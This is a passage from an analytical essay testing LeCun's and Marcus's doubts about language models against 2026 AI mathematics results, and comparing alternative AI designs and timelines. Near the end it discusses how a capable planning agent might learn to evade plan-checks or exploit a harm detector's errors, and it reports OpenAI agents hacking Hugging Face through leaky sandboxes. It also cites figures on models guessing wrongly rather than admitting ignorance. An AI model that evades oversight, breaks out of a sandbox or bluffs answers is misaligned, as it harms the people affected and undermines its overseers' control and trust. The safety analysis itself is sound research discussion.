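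LeCun was joking about the number but serious about the order, and progress has not followed that order. By 2026, AI could prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century, while robots still couldn't do a child's chores. LeCun's belief that reasoning is less complicated than it looks fits this outcome well, but his belief that researchers had to solve physical understanding first does not.

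Earlier, in January 2020, Marcus had published a list of easy problems that OpenAI's GPT-2 got wrong, as Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* recounts. When asked to complete a sentence about putting two trophies on a table and adding another, GPT-2 gave a total of five. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, saw a cycle in which critics find simple tasks that a model fails, a larger model solves them, and the critics then find slightly harder tasks and argue that those need true intelligence.

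In Astral Codex Ten's *somewhat contra marcus on ai scaling*, Alexander reconstructed the reasoning behind the lists. On his reading, Marcus thinks a system that could model the world would never make such ridiculous mistakes, so the mistakes prove that GPT models can't. On this view, more training would give them only something like a giant lookup table, however many questions they answered correctly. Alexander replied that people don't have tidy world models either. If he is right, an absurd mistake shows that a language model's understanding is patchy, and more training could fill the gaps.

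Marcus's March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* argued more broadly that enlarging neural networks would not by itself make them reliable or give them real comprehension, and that developers should combine them with the explicit symbols of older AI. The title was badly wrong if read as a forecast that progress would soon stop. The advice to combine networks with symbols has held up much better, and it is directly relevant to the mathematical results of 2026.

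### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann had posed it in 1859.

The hypothesis concerns how prime numbers are spread out. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) explained it by supposing that each whole number x had a probability of 1/ln(x) of being prime. Adding up these probabilities gives an estimate of the number of primes up to n, and the hypothesis is that this estimate is never off by much more than √n. For instance, there are about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, and the hypothesis requires the estimate to be within roughly a million of that number.

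Aaronson's title makes fun of "stochastic parrots", a dismissive name for language models that dates from 2021. The proof is 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that independent mathematicians confirmed all the steps the next day with several checking programs.

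A proof of this length is a severe test of LeCun's argument about accumulating errors. If only one line in a million contained a fatal mistake that nobody repaired, a proof of 17.4 million lines would, by his formula, have about one chance in 36 million of being correct. The proof was possible because Lean rejects faulty lines, so the model can try again. Aaronson noted that people had retracted several AI results that lacked a Lean certificate, but had not yet had to retract any that had one. This supports LeCun's view that long chains of unchecked text are unreliable, but it also shows that the problem largely disappears where a reliable checker exists.

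*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes what he and Claude each contributed. Alpöge had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him.

His main example concerns an older proof by Stepanov of a simpler version of the hypothesis. That proof depends on multiplicity, roughly the number of times an equation has the same solution. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, so Alpöge and Claude imitated multiplicity with a chain of operations called theta lifts. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or 1,000 lifts when X is a million. Alpöge expected this line to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

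Few people expected the result so soon. As recently as July, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they expected one around 2035. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

The proof came at the end of six months of rapid progress. According to Williams, in May an OpenAI model settled a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, the first time a language model had resolved a fairly well-known problem. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In October, it released 706 significant results at once.

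### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Another result from October is relevant to how much the models depend on people. The problem 3-SAT is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition involves three variables. With n variables there are 2^n possible choices, or about 10^30 for 100 variables. There were faster methods than trying them all, but most computer scientists believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that the worst-case time must still grow exponentially with n.

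OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, as the New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). OpenAI released the result on 26 October with a proof that a computer had checked in Lean. Anthropic then published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input ten days before OpenAI's release. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers had posted simpler proofs within days.

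These results are hard to describe as replayed knowledge, because nobody knew the answers beforehand. Most experts were also wrong about the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so a model that only repeated the most common opinion would have been wrong too.

### How Marcus and Yudkowsky read the proofs

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. He argued that current AI couldn't have found the proof alone, since an exceptional mathematician had guided it for months, and that human-level AI wouldn't have needed his help.

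Alpöge confirms that his guidance mattered, so Marcus is right that the proof doesn't show human-level AI. But the architecture version of the argument depends on the stronger claim that language models will never reach that level, and a collaboration in which the model did much of the difficult work doesn't support that claim. The 3-SAT algorithm is also a problem for Marcus, because Anthropic's model found the central idea without guidance.

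LeCun described such work better before it happened. In his piece with Manyika, he said that for a long time scientists would direct AI as a PhD adviser directs a student. He conceded that the system can contribute ideas of its own, as a student sometimes has a good idea the adviser hadn't thought of. He added that in some fields people might let a system run for a long time and get something meaningful. Most of this fits Alpöge's letter.

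Marcus also doubted that the proof contained much of general use. He put its length at 250,000 pages and wrote two days after the announcement that he had heard of no new techniques or concepts in it. That was too early to judge. Alpöge's letter mentions new ideas from the simplified setting, and he expected others to shorten the proof greatly. Williams reported that the proof was too long and rough for anyone to tell how much mathematicians would learn from it. The quick simplifications of the 3-SAT result suggest that a long machine proof can contain an idea people can use.

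Marcus's most important objection is that Alpöge and Claude relied on tools that have no equivalent in biology, business or robotics. They used Lean, which can check whether a proof is valid, and mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds or perhaps thousands of people had built over several years. No program can check in the same way whether a business plan is good. Marcus had predicted in 2024 that methods based on checking would help mathematics more than other fields, and so far he has been right.

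He compared the proof to the victory of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue over Garry Kasparov in 1997, an impressive feat of brute force that had little use outside chess. The comparison suits Lean and mathlib, which are useful only for work that people can express formally, but it suits Claude much less well. Engineers designed Deep Blue to play chess, and it could do nothing else. Claude is a general system that learned to do outstanding mathematics, and people also use it to write software, summarise documents and answer questions about history.

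Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, drew a much darker conclusion. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes in full, he wrote that over three decades people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 per cent. That uranium would not be ready for a bomb, but the same equipment might soon produce uranium that was.

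His point about naming the problem in advance answers a common doubt about lists of problems AI has solved. Some of the many famous problems in mathematics may happen to suit machines, so a list that leaves out the failures can make AI look stronger than it is. This kind of selection can't explain a success when people chose the problem before anyone had solved it.

Still, the hypothesis's fame as a very hard problem is not evidence that whatever solves it will be dangerous. Williams traces part of its reputation in AI circles to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which an AI given the task of proving the hypothesis turns the solar system into computing equipment. Bostrom used the story to show how a harmless-sounding goal could lead to disaster. The danger in the story comes from the AI's goal and how much power it has, and the proof of November 2026 is not evidence about either.

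Yudkowsky's prediction is therefore more important than the symbolism. He expects the methods behind the proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", and he thinks this includes building AI. He and Marcus both think the methods work best where someone can check the answer, but they disagree about how much work can be checked this way and whether AI research can be.

Each of them has some merit. Much AI research consists of writing software and measuring whether a model improves, so it is easier to test than most work. But Lean definitively accepts or rejects every line of a proof, whereas a full test of a new training method can take months and cost millions of dollars. The research on scaling laws also showed that results from small models can predict those of large ones poorly. Williams concluded that nobody knew whether the proof was an early sign of faster progress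 in AI, or whether models would solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

### LeCun's exception for mathematics and software

LeCun had already adjusted his position before the Riemann proof. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that current AI only replays accumulated human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. 박 also reported LeCun's view that AI advances gradually in many separate fields, so no superpowered AI could suddenly appear and dominate humanity.

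The exception is a reasonable response to the evidence, but it weakens his earlier explanation that language models fail to invent new things because of their design. If a system with that design can invent new mathematics, he needs another reason to expect it to fail in chemistry or economics.

*AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reports the explanation he gave in Seoul, that language models excel at predictable sequences, such as code and mathematics, whereas most information about the real world is much less predictable. This explains why a model can write routine code, but it doesn't explain the Riemann proof very well, since a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for 167 years was not predictable.

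LeCun's remarks to Manyika contain a better explanation. He said that people usually have to rate a model's answers, but a computer can run a program or check a proof, so developers can let the system rate itself. The model then gets as much practice as the developer can pay for, with reliable feedback each time. On this account, a shortage of good feedback limits language models outside mathematics and software. Developers can work on that shortage field by field, for example with simulators or automated laboratories, and it may be severe in some fields and mild in others.

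In a paper that ITHome compared with LeCun's interview, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argued that language models can't replace human genius because they don't make creative leaps. He thought AI should gain physical intuition from simulated experience before deriving formulas or writing code. Claude's suggestion about the chain of theta lifts, as Alpöge describes it, looks like a counterexample, and Claude made it without such simulated experience.

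### Exam questions and guessing

Some progress has come in fields without a proof checker. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, with answers that experts already know. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the best model answered 8 per cent of the full set correctly. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that a model using tools scored 74.2 per cent.

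Mathematics can't account for the whole increase. It makes up about two fifths of the questions, so even if Claude Fable 5.2 got all of those right, it must also have got more than half of the others right. But a high score on the exam can't refute what LeCun said in Seoul, because the questions have known answers, and a system that was extremely good at retrieving and combining existing knowledge could do very well on them.

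Models have also become better at long tasks. They now often complete software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, usually as agents that can run their code and see what goes wrong. In 2022 a critic could reasonably have expected accumulating errors to prevent this.

A weakness that Marcus has complained about for years remains. Language models often make up an answer when they don't know the right one. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with questions of fact, by counting how often a model guesses wrongly instead of admitting that it doesn't know. In late 2026 it found these rates:

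| Model | Wrong guesses, as a share of questions it didn't answer correctly |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

If each model faced 100 questions and answered 60 correctly, then at these rates GPT-6.2 Astra would give wrong answers to about 24 of the other 40, and Gemini 4 Argon to about two.

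The high rates support Marcus's complaint that impressive models are still unreliable, but the spread is harder for him to explain. All four are large language models with further training, so if their basic design caused the guessing, they should all guess about equally often. The differences suggest that much depends on how developers train a model and whether they reward it for answering "I don't know". A low rate doesn't show that a model answers more questions correctly, since a model that declined every question would score zero.

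### Robots and learning from little experience

LeCun's case is strongest in the physical world. In Seoul he pointed out that no robot can do what a 10-year-old can do without training. He also said that no car is fully autonomous, or "level five", which means able to drive itself anywhere a person could, although any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice. He concluded that understanding the real world is harder than understanding language, which "turns out to be easy".

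In 2022 he told Fridman that the need for enormous numbers of trials was "why we don't have self driving cars". Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, so he has to limit the claim to level five autonomy. His point about practice still holds, since engineers needed years of driving data and simulation to build cars that work under limited conditions.

Household robots remain further behind. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports that LeCun contrasted AI that proves theorems with robots that struggle with ordinary chores. Quentin Garrido, a researcher at LeCun's company AMI Labs, spoke about industrial robots at another event in Seoul two days later. *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다* (김, 2026) reports that the research he presented included a case in which robots succeeded at 70 per cent of their tasks. That rate would be too low for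 most factories.

LeCun blames this on language models' poor grasp of cause and effect. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports that at a Paris conference in July 2026, he accepted that they could pass the bar exam and write code, but called them "completely useless, essentially" for signals such as industrial sensor data. He has also tried to show that size is no substitute for the right training. In October, he and Randall Balestriero described a small model that they said represented the world better than a language model 660 times as large, according to Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (2026).

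But a robot can fail for several reasons. Robot hands and sensors are expensive and fragile, and nobody has a collection of recorded movements comparable to the text on the internet. These problems would slow down any method, including LeCun's. To blame the language model in particular, he would need to show that a robot with the same body and the same data does much better with a different AI design.

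How much the weakness matters also depends on the definition of human-level AI. If it means matching people at nearly all kinds of mental work, a system could come close while still being unable to load a dishwasher. LeCun would answer that loading a dishwasher is mental work, because a person has to predict how plates behave and plan what to do with them. That is fair, and by his definition the models have not reached human level. But people who worry about AI catastrophe are mostly thinking of skills such as hacking, persuasion and AI research, and poor performance at household chores is weak evidence of how soon models will have those skills.

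Language models need a great deal of data to learn, which is a more general weakness than clumsiness. They still have this weakness, but the new mathematics shows that inefficient learners can reach an extraordinary level in some fields, as long as developers can supply enough data and feedback.

### What counts as a language model

Whether the results of 2026 count against LeCun depends on what he means by an LLM. The term covers systems that differ a good deal:

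| System | What developers have added | Is it a pure LLM? |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained only to continue text | Nothing | Yes |
| A model that developers also train on checked answers and then run alone | A checker during training | Yes when it runs, but not in how it learned |
| A model that writes many answers, with a second network to pick the best | Search | No, according to LeCun |
| Claude in the Riemann proof | Lean, mathlib and a mathematician | No |

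Read narrowly, LeCun's claim applies to the first row. Nothing that happened in 2026 refutes it, and it may well be true that nobody could reach human level by training a model on more and more text and then letting it write without checks. But the leading laboratories also train their models on problems with checked answers and give them tools. LeCun's warning about training on text alone doesn't fully describe today's language models either, since he said in Seoul that they are good at capturing knowledge from text, images and video.

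Read broadly, the claim covers every system with a language model at its core. That would be much more reassuring, because it would apply to the systems people are worried about. But the new results put this broader claim in doubt, since systems of this kind have done original mathematics. Nobody has shown where their progress will stop.

The architecture version of the argument sounds well supported when its defenders talk about pure LLMs, because the objections to unchecked text are good, but it sounds relevant when they talk about the AI industry. Someone who accepts the claim about pure LLMs and then stops worrying about the industry's systems has applied it to a different kind of system without noticing.

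The second row of the table, which includes the Qwen3 reasoning models that Sinha and colleagues tested, is the hardest to classify. These models wrote one token after another with no outside help, so they were pure LLMs when they ran. LeCun's argument implies that their earlier mistakes should have led to new ones, but they did not. Either he counts these models as pure LLMs, and his objections to the design are weaker than he suggests, or he doesn't, and hardly any model that companies now sell is an LLM in his sense.

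LeCun and Marcus can reasonably reply that they said language models lacked something, and that developers made progress by adding it. Claude proposed steps and Lean checked them, which is the division of work LeCun recommends. Marcus called for combining neural networks with symbolic systems, and he describes Lean as one. On this view, the Riemann proof confirms what they said, and people who credit the language model alone have misunderstood why it worked.

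This is largely right as a claim about what makes AI systems succeed, and both of them deserve credit for it. But the parts other than the language model already existed. LeCun himself dates the basic idea of searching among candidates to the 1960s, and mathematicians had used Lean and mathlib for years without coming close to proving the Riemann hypothesis. The proof became possible when a language model was good enough to propose the steps. Each part was necessary, so neither the checker nor the model should get all the credit.

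The reply also does little to show that worry is premature. A missing component gives us more time only if it is hard to supply, and knowing that something is missing doesn't tell us whether it is. LeCun told Manyika that human-level AI still needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs", but attaching a proof checker to a language model did not require one. Engineers may close the remaining gaps quickly if they resemble the one the proof checker filled, but gaps like the one between a chatbot and a robot that can clear any table may last much longer.

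The same ambiguity will make LeCun's boldest current forecast difficult to judge. He predicted in 2026 that language models would be obsolete within about five years, or by around 2031. Garrido proposed in Seoul that robots combine a world model with a vision-language-action model, which chooses movements quickly and is usually built around a language model. If such combinations take over, LeCun can say that language models on their own have become obsolete, and the companies that make language models can say that their models have learned to plan.

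## If language models fall short, how soon could something else succeed?

The architecture version of the argument also depends on its second premise, that no other route to human-level AI is near. This is easiest to check against the views of researchers who expect language models to fall short and are working on something else, several of whom have given dates for human-level AI.

### LeCun's estimates in order

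| Date | LeCun's estimate | Where |
|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | Researchers are decades from matching human intelligence | Castellanos |
| April 2023 | Human-level AI within the next few decades | Debate with Ng on the six-month pause |
| March 2024 | At least a decade, and probably much more | Lex Fridman Podcast |
| July 2025 | Possibly within a decade, but at least five years just to get on a good path | Digital Watch |
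| April 2026 | At the very best, on a good path within five years | Brown University |

While he was still at Meta, Yann LeCun said he did not expect AGI in the next five years (The Decoder, *Meta's Yann LeCun says he expects AGI "clearly not in the next 5 years"*).

Digital Watch's summary of LeCun's 2025 estimate gives 5 to 10 years for human-level AI, but he was more guarded in the transcript below it. He said that five years was the shortest time he could imagine for "being on a good path", that it could be 10, and that it was probably more. In another interview he said it would take 5 to 10 years if every plan succeeded and no unexpected obstacle appeared, conditions he thought almost certain not to be met.

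Yet in the same answer in 2025, LeCun said that machines might match or surpass people in pretty much all domains "possibly within the next decade". So he probably expects it to take more than ten years but accepts some chance that it will happen sooner. That position is reasonable, but it supports the argument much less than Ng's timeline of centuries did. To show that worry is premature, LeCun would have to say that arrival within a decade or so is very unlikely, and he has called it possible.

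His minimum was five years in both July 2025 and April 2026, so the earliest date moved from the middle of 2030 to the spring of 2031. This may mean that progress on his own approach has been slower than he hoped, or only that he was using five years as a round number.

### Other researchers who expect a new idea

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, is as critical of language models as LeCun is. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him in September 2025, summarised his position in *Richard Sutton* as being that language models cannot learn on the job, so developers will need a new architecture that can, no matter how much they scale existing models. Such a system would learn continually, as animals do, and would need no special training phase. In May 2026, Sutton gave a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on the architecture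 that he believes can make superintelligence possible (The Tech, 2026).

Sutton's proposal is called OaK. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes it as a reinforcement-learning system that plans with a model of its environment and keeps learning in every part while it is in use. The system learns a separate learning speed for each learned weight and keeps creating new abstractions from its experience. The essay *The Bitter Return* reports that Sutton puts the chance of AGI at 25 per cent by 2030 and 50 per cent by 2040, and that he admits he has no solution to one of OaK's obstacles. In another account, the 25 per cent refers to understanding intelligence, in which case a working machine could come later.

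Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, expects the other leading companies' approach to stall, though they might still earn "stupendous revenue". When Patel asked him in November 2025 how long it would take to build a system that learns as well as a person and then becomes superhuman, he answered 5 to 20 years.

Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, is less hostile to language models. In Patel's *Andrej Karpathy*, an October 2025 interview, he said it would take about a decade to make AI agents that an employer would choose over a human employee or intern. He said that existing agents could not, for instance, remember what people told them or use a computer well enough. He called these problems tractable but difficult. When Patel asked why he had chosen ten years rather than one or fifty, he said that it "just feels like a decade" after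 some 15 years of watching other people's predictions.

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests of how efficiently a system learns in unfamiliar situations, has proposed another route. As The Decoder describes it, a neural network would build a library of reusable ideas and suggest promising combinations of them for each new problem. A symbolic search would then assemble the ideas into a program, and any useful new idea would go into the library. His laboratory, NDEA, is working on this. Lightcone (2026), a podcast that interviewed him in March, reported that he doubts scaling existing systems will be enough.

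The next table shows the deadline for starting preparation for each date if preparation takes 20 years, as in the earlier illustration, or a more hopeful 5.

| Estimate | Arrival | Latest start if preparation takes 5 years | Latest start if it takes 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever, early end | 2030 | 2025 | 2010 |
| Sutton, 25 per cent chance | 2030 | 2025 | 2010 |
| Karpathy | 2035 | 2030 | 2015 |
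| Sutton, even chance | 2040 | 2035 | 2020 |
| Sutskever, late end | 2045 | 2040 | 2025 |

If preparation takes 20 years, every date in the last column has passed. If it takes 5, most of these forecasts leave time to wait. But someone who accepts Sutton's odds and waits until 2035 has a one-in-four chance of starting at least five years after AGI arrives. These researchers fit a pattern Helen Toner described in 2025: even people with "long" timelines expect human-level AI within 10 or 20 years.

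These numbers are all the impressions of experienced people, not the results of calculations. Sutskever and LeCun each run or chair a company that depends on investors believing in success within a reasonable time, which gives them a motive to choose early dates. But a critic who rejects the dates for this reason still needs other evidence that success is far away, and past AI forecasts have been both too early and too late.

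### What AMI Labs has built so far

The best-funded attempt at another route is LeCun's. He left Meta in November 2025, and said at Davos in January that this was partly because the company had decided to concentrate on language models (Fortune, 2026). According to FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs*, he incorporated AMI Labs in Paris in December, and in March 2026 it raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment.

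By August, LeCun's company had published theoretical papers on JEPA, his method of predicting a summary of the future instead of every detail, but it had not released a model that outsiders could test. LeCun told the BBC in July that the company would spend the rest of the year refining its model and hoped for industrial uses in 2027.

Some evidence about LeCun's method comes from V-JEPA 2, a 2025 model from his time at Meta that learned from video. Language Log reports that after further training on less than 62 hours of robot video, it could plan a robot's movements. That it needed so little robot video supports LeCun's claim that a machine can learn most of what it needs by watching, but planning a robot's next movements is much simpler than planning a trip to Paris. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that papers from LeCun's circle in late May 2026 supported JEPA's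 training target in theory but found that existing models were brittle.

FutureSearch forecast that AMI would most likely release its first public product or model around May 2028, with an 80 per cent range from March 2027 to January 2031. It gave a 15 per cent chance that a world model would beat the leading language models on a recognised benchmark before 2028. The forecaster admits to believing in language models, so LeCun's supporters may find 15 per cent too low. Even if AMI fails to beat any language model by 2028, it could still succeed in 2035, which would be soon enough to worry about.

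AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, told TechCrunch that world models would complement language models, not replace them. LeCun similarly said in the 2025 discussion that he expected language models to keep a role in turning thoughts into words. When the moderator asked whether they would ever reach human level, he replied that "something will get there" but that people would no longer call it an LLM. His route to human-level AI may therefore include much of what the industry has already built, which would shorten it.

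### Reasons to expect a quick change

Most of what a new design needs already exists. In LeCun's plan, nearly all the modules are deep neural networks that engineers would train by gradient descent, which improves a network through many small corrections. Engineers train language models the same way, so they could use the same chips and data centres. Karpathy pointed out to Patel that the transformer, the type of neural network inside language models, learns from audio or video as readily as from text. Chollet's symbolic search might suit the chips less well, but its neural part would run on them easily.

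Funding could also grow quickly. The $1.03 billion AMI has raised would have covered about ten days of Anthropic's computing spending in the third quarter of 2026. If a company of that size moved a tenth of its computing to a promising new design, the design would have about $4 billion a year, four times AMI's total. Alternatives could therefore receive much more after a convincing result than their modest funding today suggests.

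If one company found the right approach, its success would also help its rivals. Sutskever told Patel that they wouldn't know how the approach worked, but they would know that something different was possible, "and that is information". They would then try to work it out. He said this has happened before in AI: one company made an advance, and after a while others produced something similar.

Large changes in AI research have been fairly frequent. Karpathy said he had lived through two or three "seismic shifts" in about 15 years and expected more, since they come with "almost surprising regularity". If such shifts arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next ten years is between 74 and 86 per cent. The chance of progress towards human-level AI is lower, because Karpathy considers one of the shifts on his list, the enthusiasm around 2013 for training agents on Atari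 games, a misstep. Still, this record suggests that the field will probably look different in 2036.

Language models can also speed up the search for AI designs that could replace them. They can do a day's software work, and one found the core of the 3-SAT algorithm without human help, so they should be useful for writing and testing new designs. The time saved depends on what slows the research down. Suppose a ten-year project is half programming and analysis and half waiting for experiments. If AI makes the first half ten times faster, the project takes five and a half years. However fast that half became, the project would still take at least five years unless the models also chose better experiments, so that researchers could run fewer of them.

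This last reason is a problem for the architecture version. A language model that cannot reach human level could still shorten the time until something else does, so the limits of such models become less reassuring as they get better at research.

### Reasons to expect a slow one

New designs have often taken a long time to become useful. LeCun built the convolutional neural network, which recognises images, in the late 1980s (The Next Web, *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, 2026). Most of the field took up neural networks only after 2012, when AlexNet, a convolutional network, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. LeCun published his plan for world models in 2022. If they took as long as convolutional networks to be widely adopted, that would happen in the mid-2040s.

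Karpathy gave Patel the example of Universe, a project he worked on at OpenAI to train an agent to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It failed because an agent that presses keys at random almost never earns a reward, so it has nothing to learn from. Developers now train agents for the same job by starting from a language model that can already interpret what is on the page. Karpathy concluded that Universe had come "way too early", and that researchers had several times tried to build the complete system before they had the parts.

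Both delays ended when a missing ingredient became available. Convolutional networks needed more data and faster chips, while Universe needed a language model. The industry now has data, chips and language models, so a new design could succeed sooner than the old ones did. But it may lack something else, and nobody can predict how long that will take to find. Sutton's unsolved obstacle may be an example. LeCun said in 2025 that he had been working on learning from video for almost 20 years, and the method he now prefers has yet to produce a system with the general abilities of a cat.

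The industry's focus on language models may also slow the search for alternatives. Fortune reported that LeCun complained at Davos that the industry was "completely LLM-pilled". If most of the talent and computing power goes to language models, fewer people are looking for other approaches, and a good one may go unnoticed for years.

Funding is also uncertain. In June, LeCun warned that AI companies faced a "big bubble explosion" unless they raised their prices (Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*). If language models disappointed investors badly enough, funding for every kind of AI might dry up, as it did after earlier disappointments. But after a collapse the data centres would remain, computing time would be cheaper, and thousands of experienced researchers would be looking for something new to work on. And if Sutskever is right that companies could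 stall and still earn enormous revenue, a technical limit might not cause a collapse.

Routes that depend on robots have the extra problem that a robot cannot practise faster than real time. Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, told the 2026 World Robot Conference that the biggest bottleneck was poor generalisation, meaning that robots cope badly with situations unlike those in their training (Wenhui Bao, 2026). LeCun's method would suffer less from slow practice if it can learn mostly from video, as V-JEPA 2 did, and Chollet's route doesn't need robots.

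Ample chips and money are the main reasons to expect quick success, but they can't guarantee that someone will have the right idea by a given year, so discovery could take 2 years or 30. Once someone has the idea, the same resources would make development much faster than it was for convolutional networks. There would probably be a wait of unknown length, then a short period of very rapid work. That would make it hard to prepare, because the signal to start may come only when little time is left.

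### Whether LeCun's 2022 plan counts as a design

LeCun argues that preparation should wait until there is a design, which in April 2023 he described as a blueprint with at least a chance of reaching human intelligence. He had already published a candidate in his 2022 paper on an agent built around a world model.

The paper seems to meet the condition as worded. LeCun evidently thinks his plan has a chance, since he has devoted a company to it. OaK and Chollet's system are blueprints in the same sense, although at most one of the three is likely to be right.

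He could reply that a diagram becomes a design only once somebody has built enough of it to know that it works. Aircraft designers in 1925 had sketches of many machines that never flew, and trying to make all of them safe would have wasted effort. This is a fair point and fits Ord's warning that early work may address the wrong problem. On this stricter reading, the condition has still not been met, because nobody has shown that a JEPA system can plan at several levels or match a cat's abilities.

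However, the stricter reading makes waiting more dangerous. If a design counts only after a working system has shown that it can reach animal level, safety work has to fit between that demonstration and human-level AI. LeCun expects this period to be long enough for people to add guardrails as they go.

His other opinions suggest a shorter period. He appeared on the podcast The Information Bottleneck in December 2025, and according to the description of that episode, *EP20* (2025), he explained why the hardest problem in AI is reaching the level of a dog, not a human. He had argued in 2022 that whatever separates people from other animals can't be very complicated. If reaching a dog's level is the hard part, getting from there to a person's may be quick, especially when rival companies with large data centres have just learned that the method works. A cat-level machine would then give little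 warning of a human-level one.

LeCun wants a design first because he thinks nobody can do useful safety work without one. That claim can be tested, since safety researchers have examined his plan.

### What safety researchers found in the plan

Ivan Vendrov wrote the forum post *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* soon after LeCun's paper appeared. He assumes that the first AI to transform the world will follow LeCun's plan, and asks what safety researchers should do.

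Some of Vendrov's findings are encouraging. Because the agent plans with explicit predictions, people who could read them could see what it was going to do and block any plan that led to a catastrophe before it acted. A very capable agent might learn how this check worked and avoid it, but Vendrov thought defenders would have a big advantage. The check depends on each module doing only its own job. If engineers train all the modules together, the world model might begin to influence decisions as well as predict, and its predictions would be a less reliable guide to what the agent would do.

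Vendrov was more worried about the agent's motives, which come from the fixed costs as adjusted by the configurator. The paper mentions adding costs that act as guardrails but doesn't say what they are or how the configurator would learn to use them. He also expected safe or dangerous behaviour to emerge from how the modules interact, so nobody could predict it from the blueprint.

That second finding partly supports LeCun. If the important behaviour appears only in a finished system, much of the safety work has to be done by testing finished systems. But Vendrov also drew a conclusion that requires starting early. Safety would depend on how much power operators gave an agent and how carefully they checked its plans, and he expected each extra "nine" of reliability to cost about ten times as much. Reaching 99.999 per cent would then cost 1,000 times as much as reaching 99 per cent, and every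 company would be tempted to stop sooner than its rivals. Agreements to prevent this would take years to negotiate, and the negotiators wouldn't need to know how the world model worked.

In the discussion below the post, Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI modelled on the brain, was more pessimistic than Vendrov on one point and more optimistic on another. He thought that understanding the inside of such a system would be extraordinarily hard, if not impossible, though even harder in other designs. He was more hopeful about shaping its motives, because engineers choose the basic drives and the training data. He thought the most important question was whether the agent was trying to cause a catastrophe, and he considered this a hard problem that nobody had shown to be hopeless.

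Another commenter asked what a guardrail could consist of. To forbid harm to people, engineers have to identify people and harm inside a world model that the machine has learned for itself, where both are only patterns in long lists of numbers. They could train a detector to recognise those patterns, but a planner that searches for whichever plan scores best on its objective will also find the detector's mistakes. Suppose it considers a million plans, of which 10,000 would hurt someone, and the detector catches 99.9 per cent of those and misses ten. If one of the ten scores better than every safe plan, the planner will choose it.

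LeCun responded to such worries in the 2025 discussion that Digital Watch transcribed. He said that a system of his design would be safe by construction because it "can do nothing else" but accomplish its objective within its guardrails. A language model, he said, has only the weak objective that its user writes in a prompt. He admitted that choosing objectives and guardrails that rule out dangerous actions was "not a solved problem", though he thought people could solve it.

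The first part of this answer is less reassuring than he intends. When Forlini asked him about OpenAI's agents, which had hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, he replied that they were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed the leaky sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained them. If he is right, the agents caused harm while obeying their objective, and a system that can only pursue its objective needs even better guardrails. In the second part, he concedes that nobody yet knows how to specify those guardrails. This is a well-defined research problem about a published design, and people can work on it before anyone has built a machine as clever as a cat.

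## Do researchers who doubt language models agree that worry is premature?

LeCun doubts that language models can reach human level, and he isn't worried about extinction. Marcus and Byrnes share his doubt but are not relaxed, so the doubt alone doesn't explain his lack of worry. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, are calmer about superintelligence, but for reasons that have little to do with the limits of language models.

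### LeCun and Marcus

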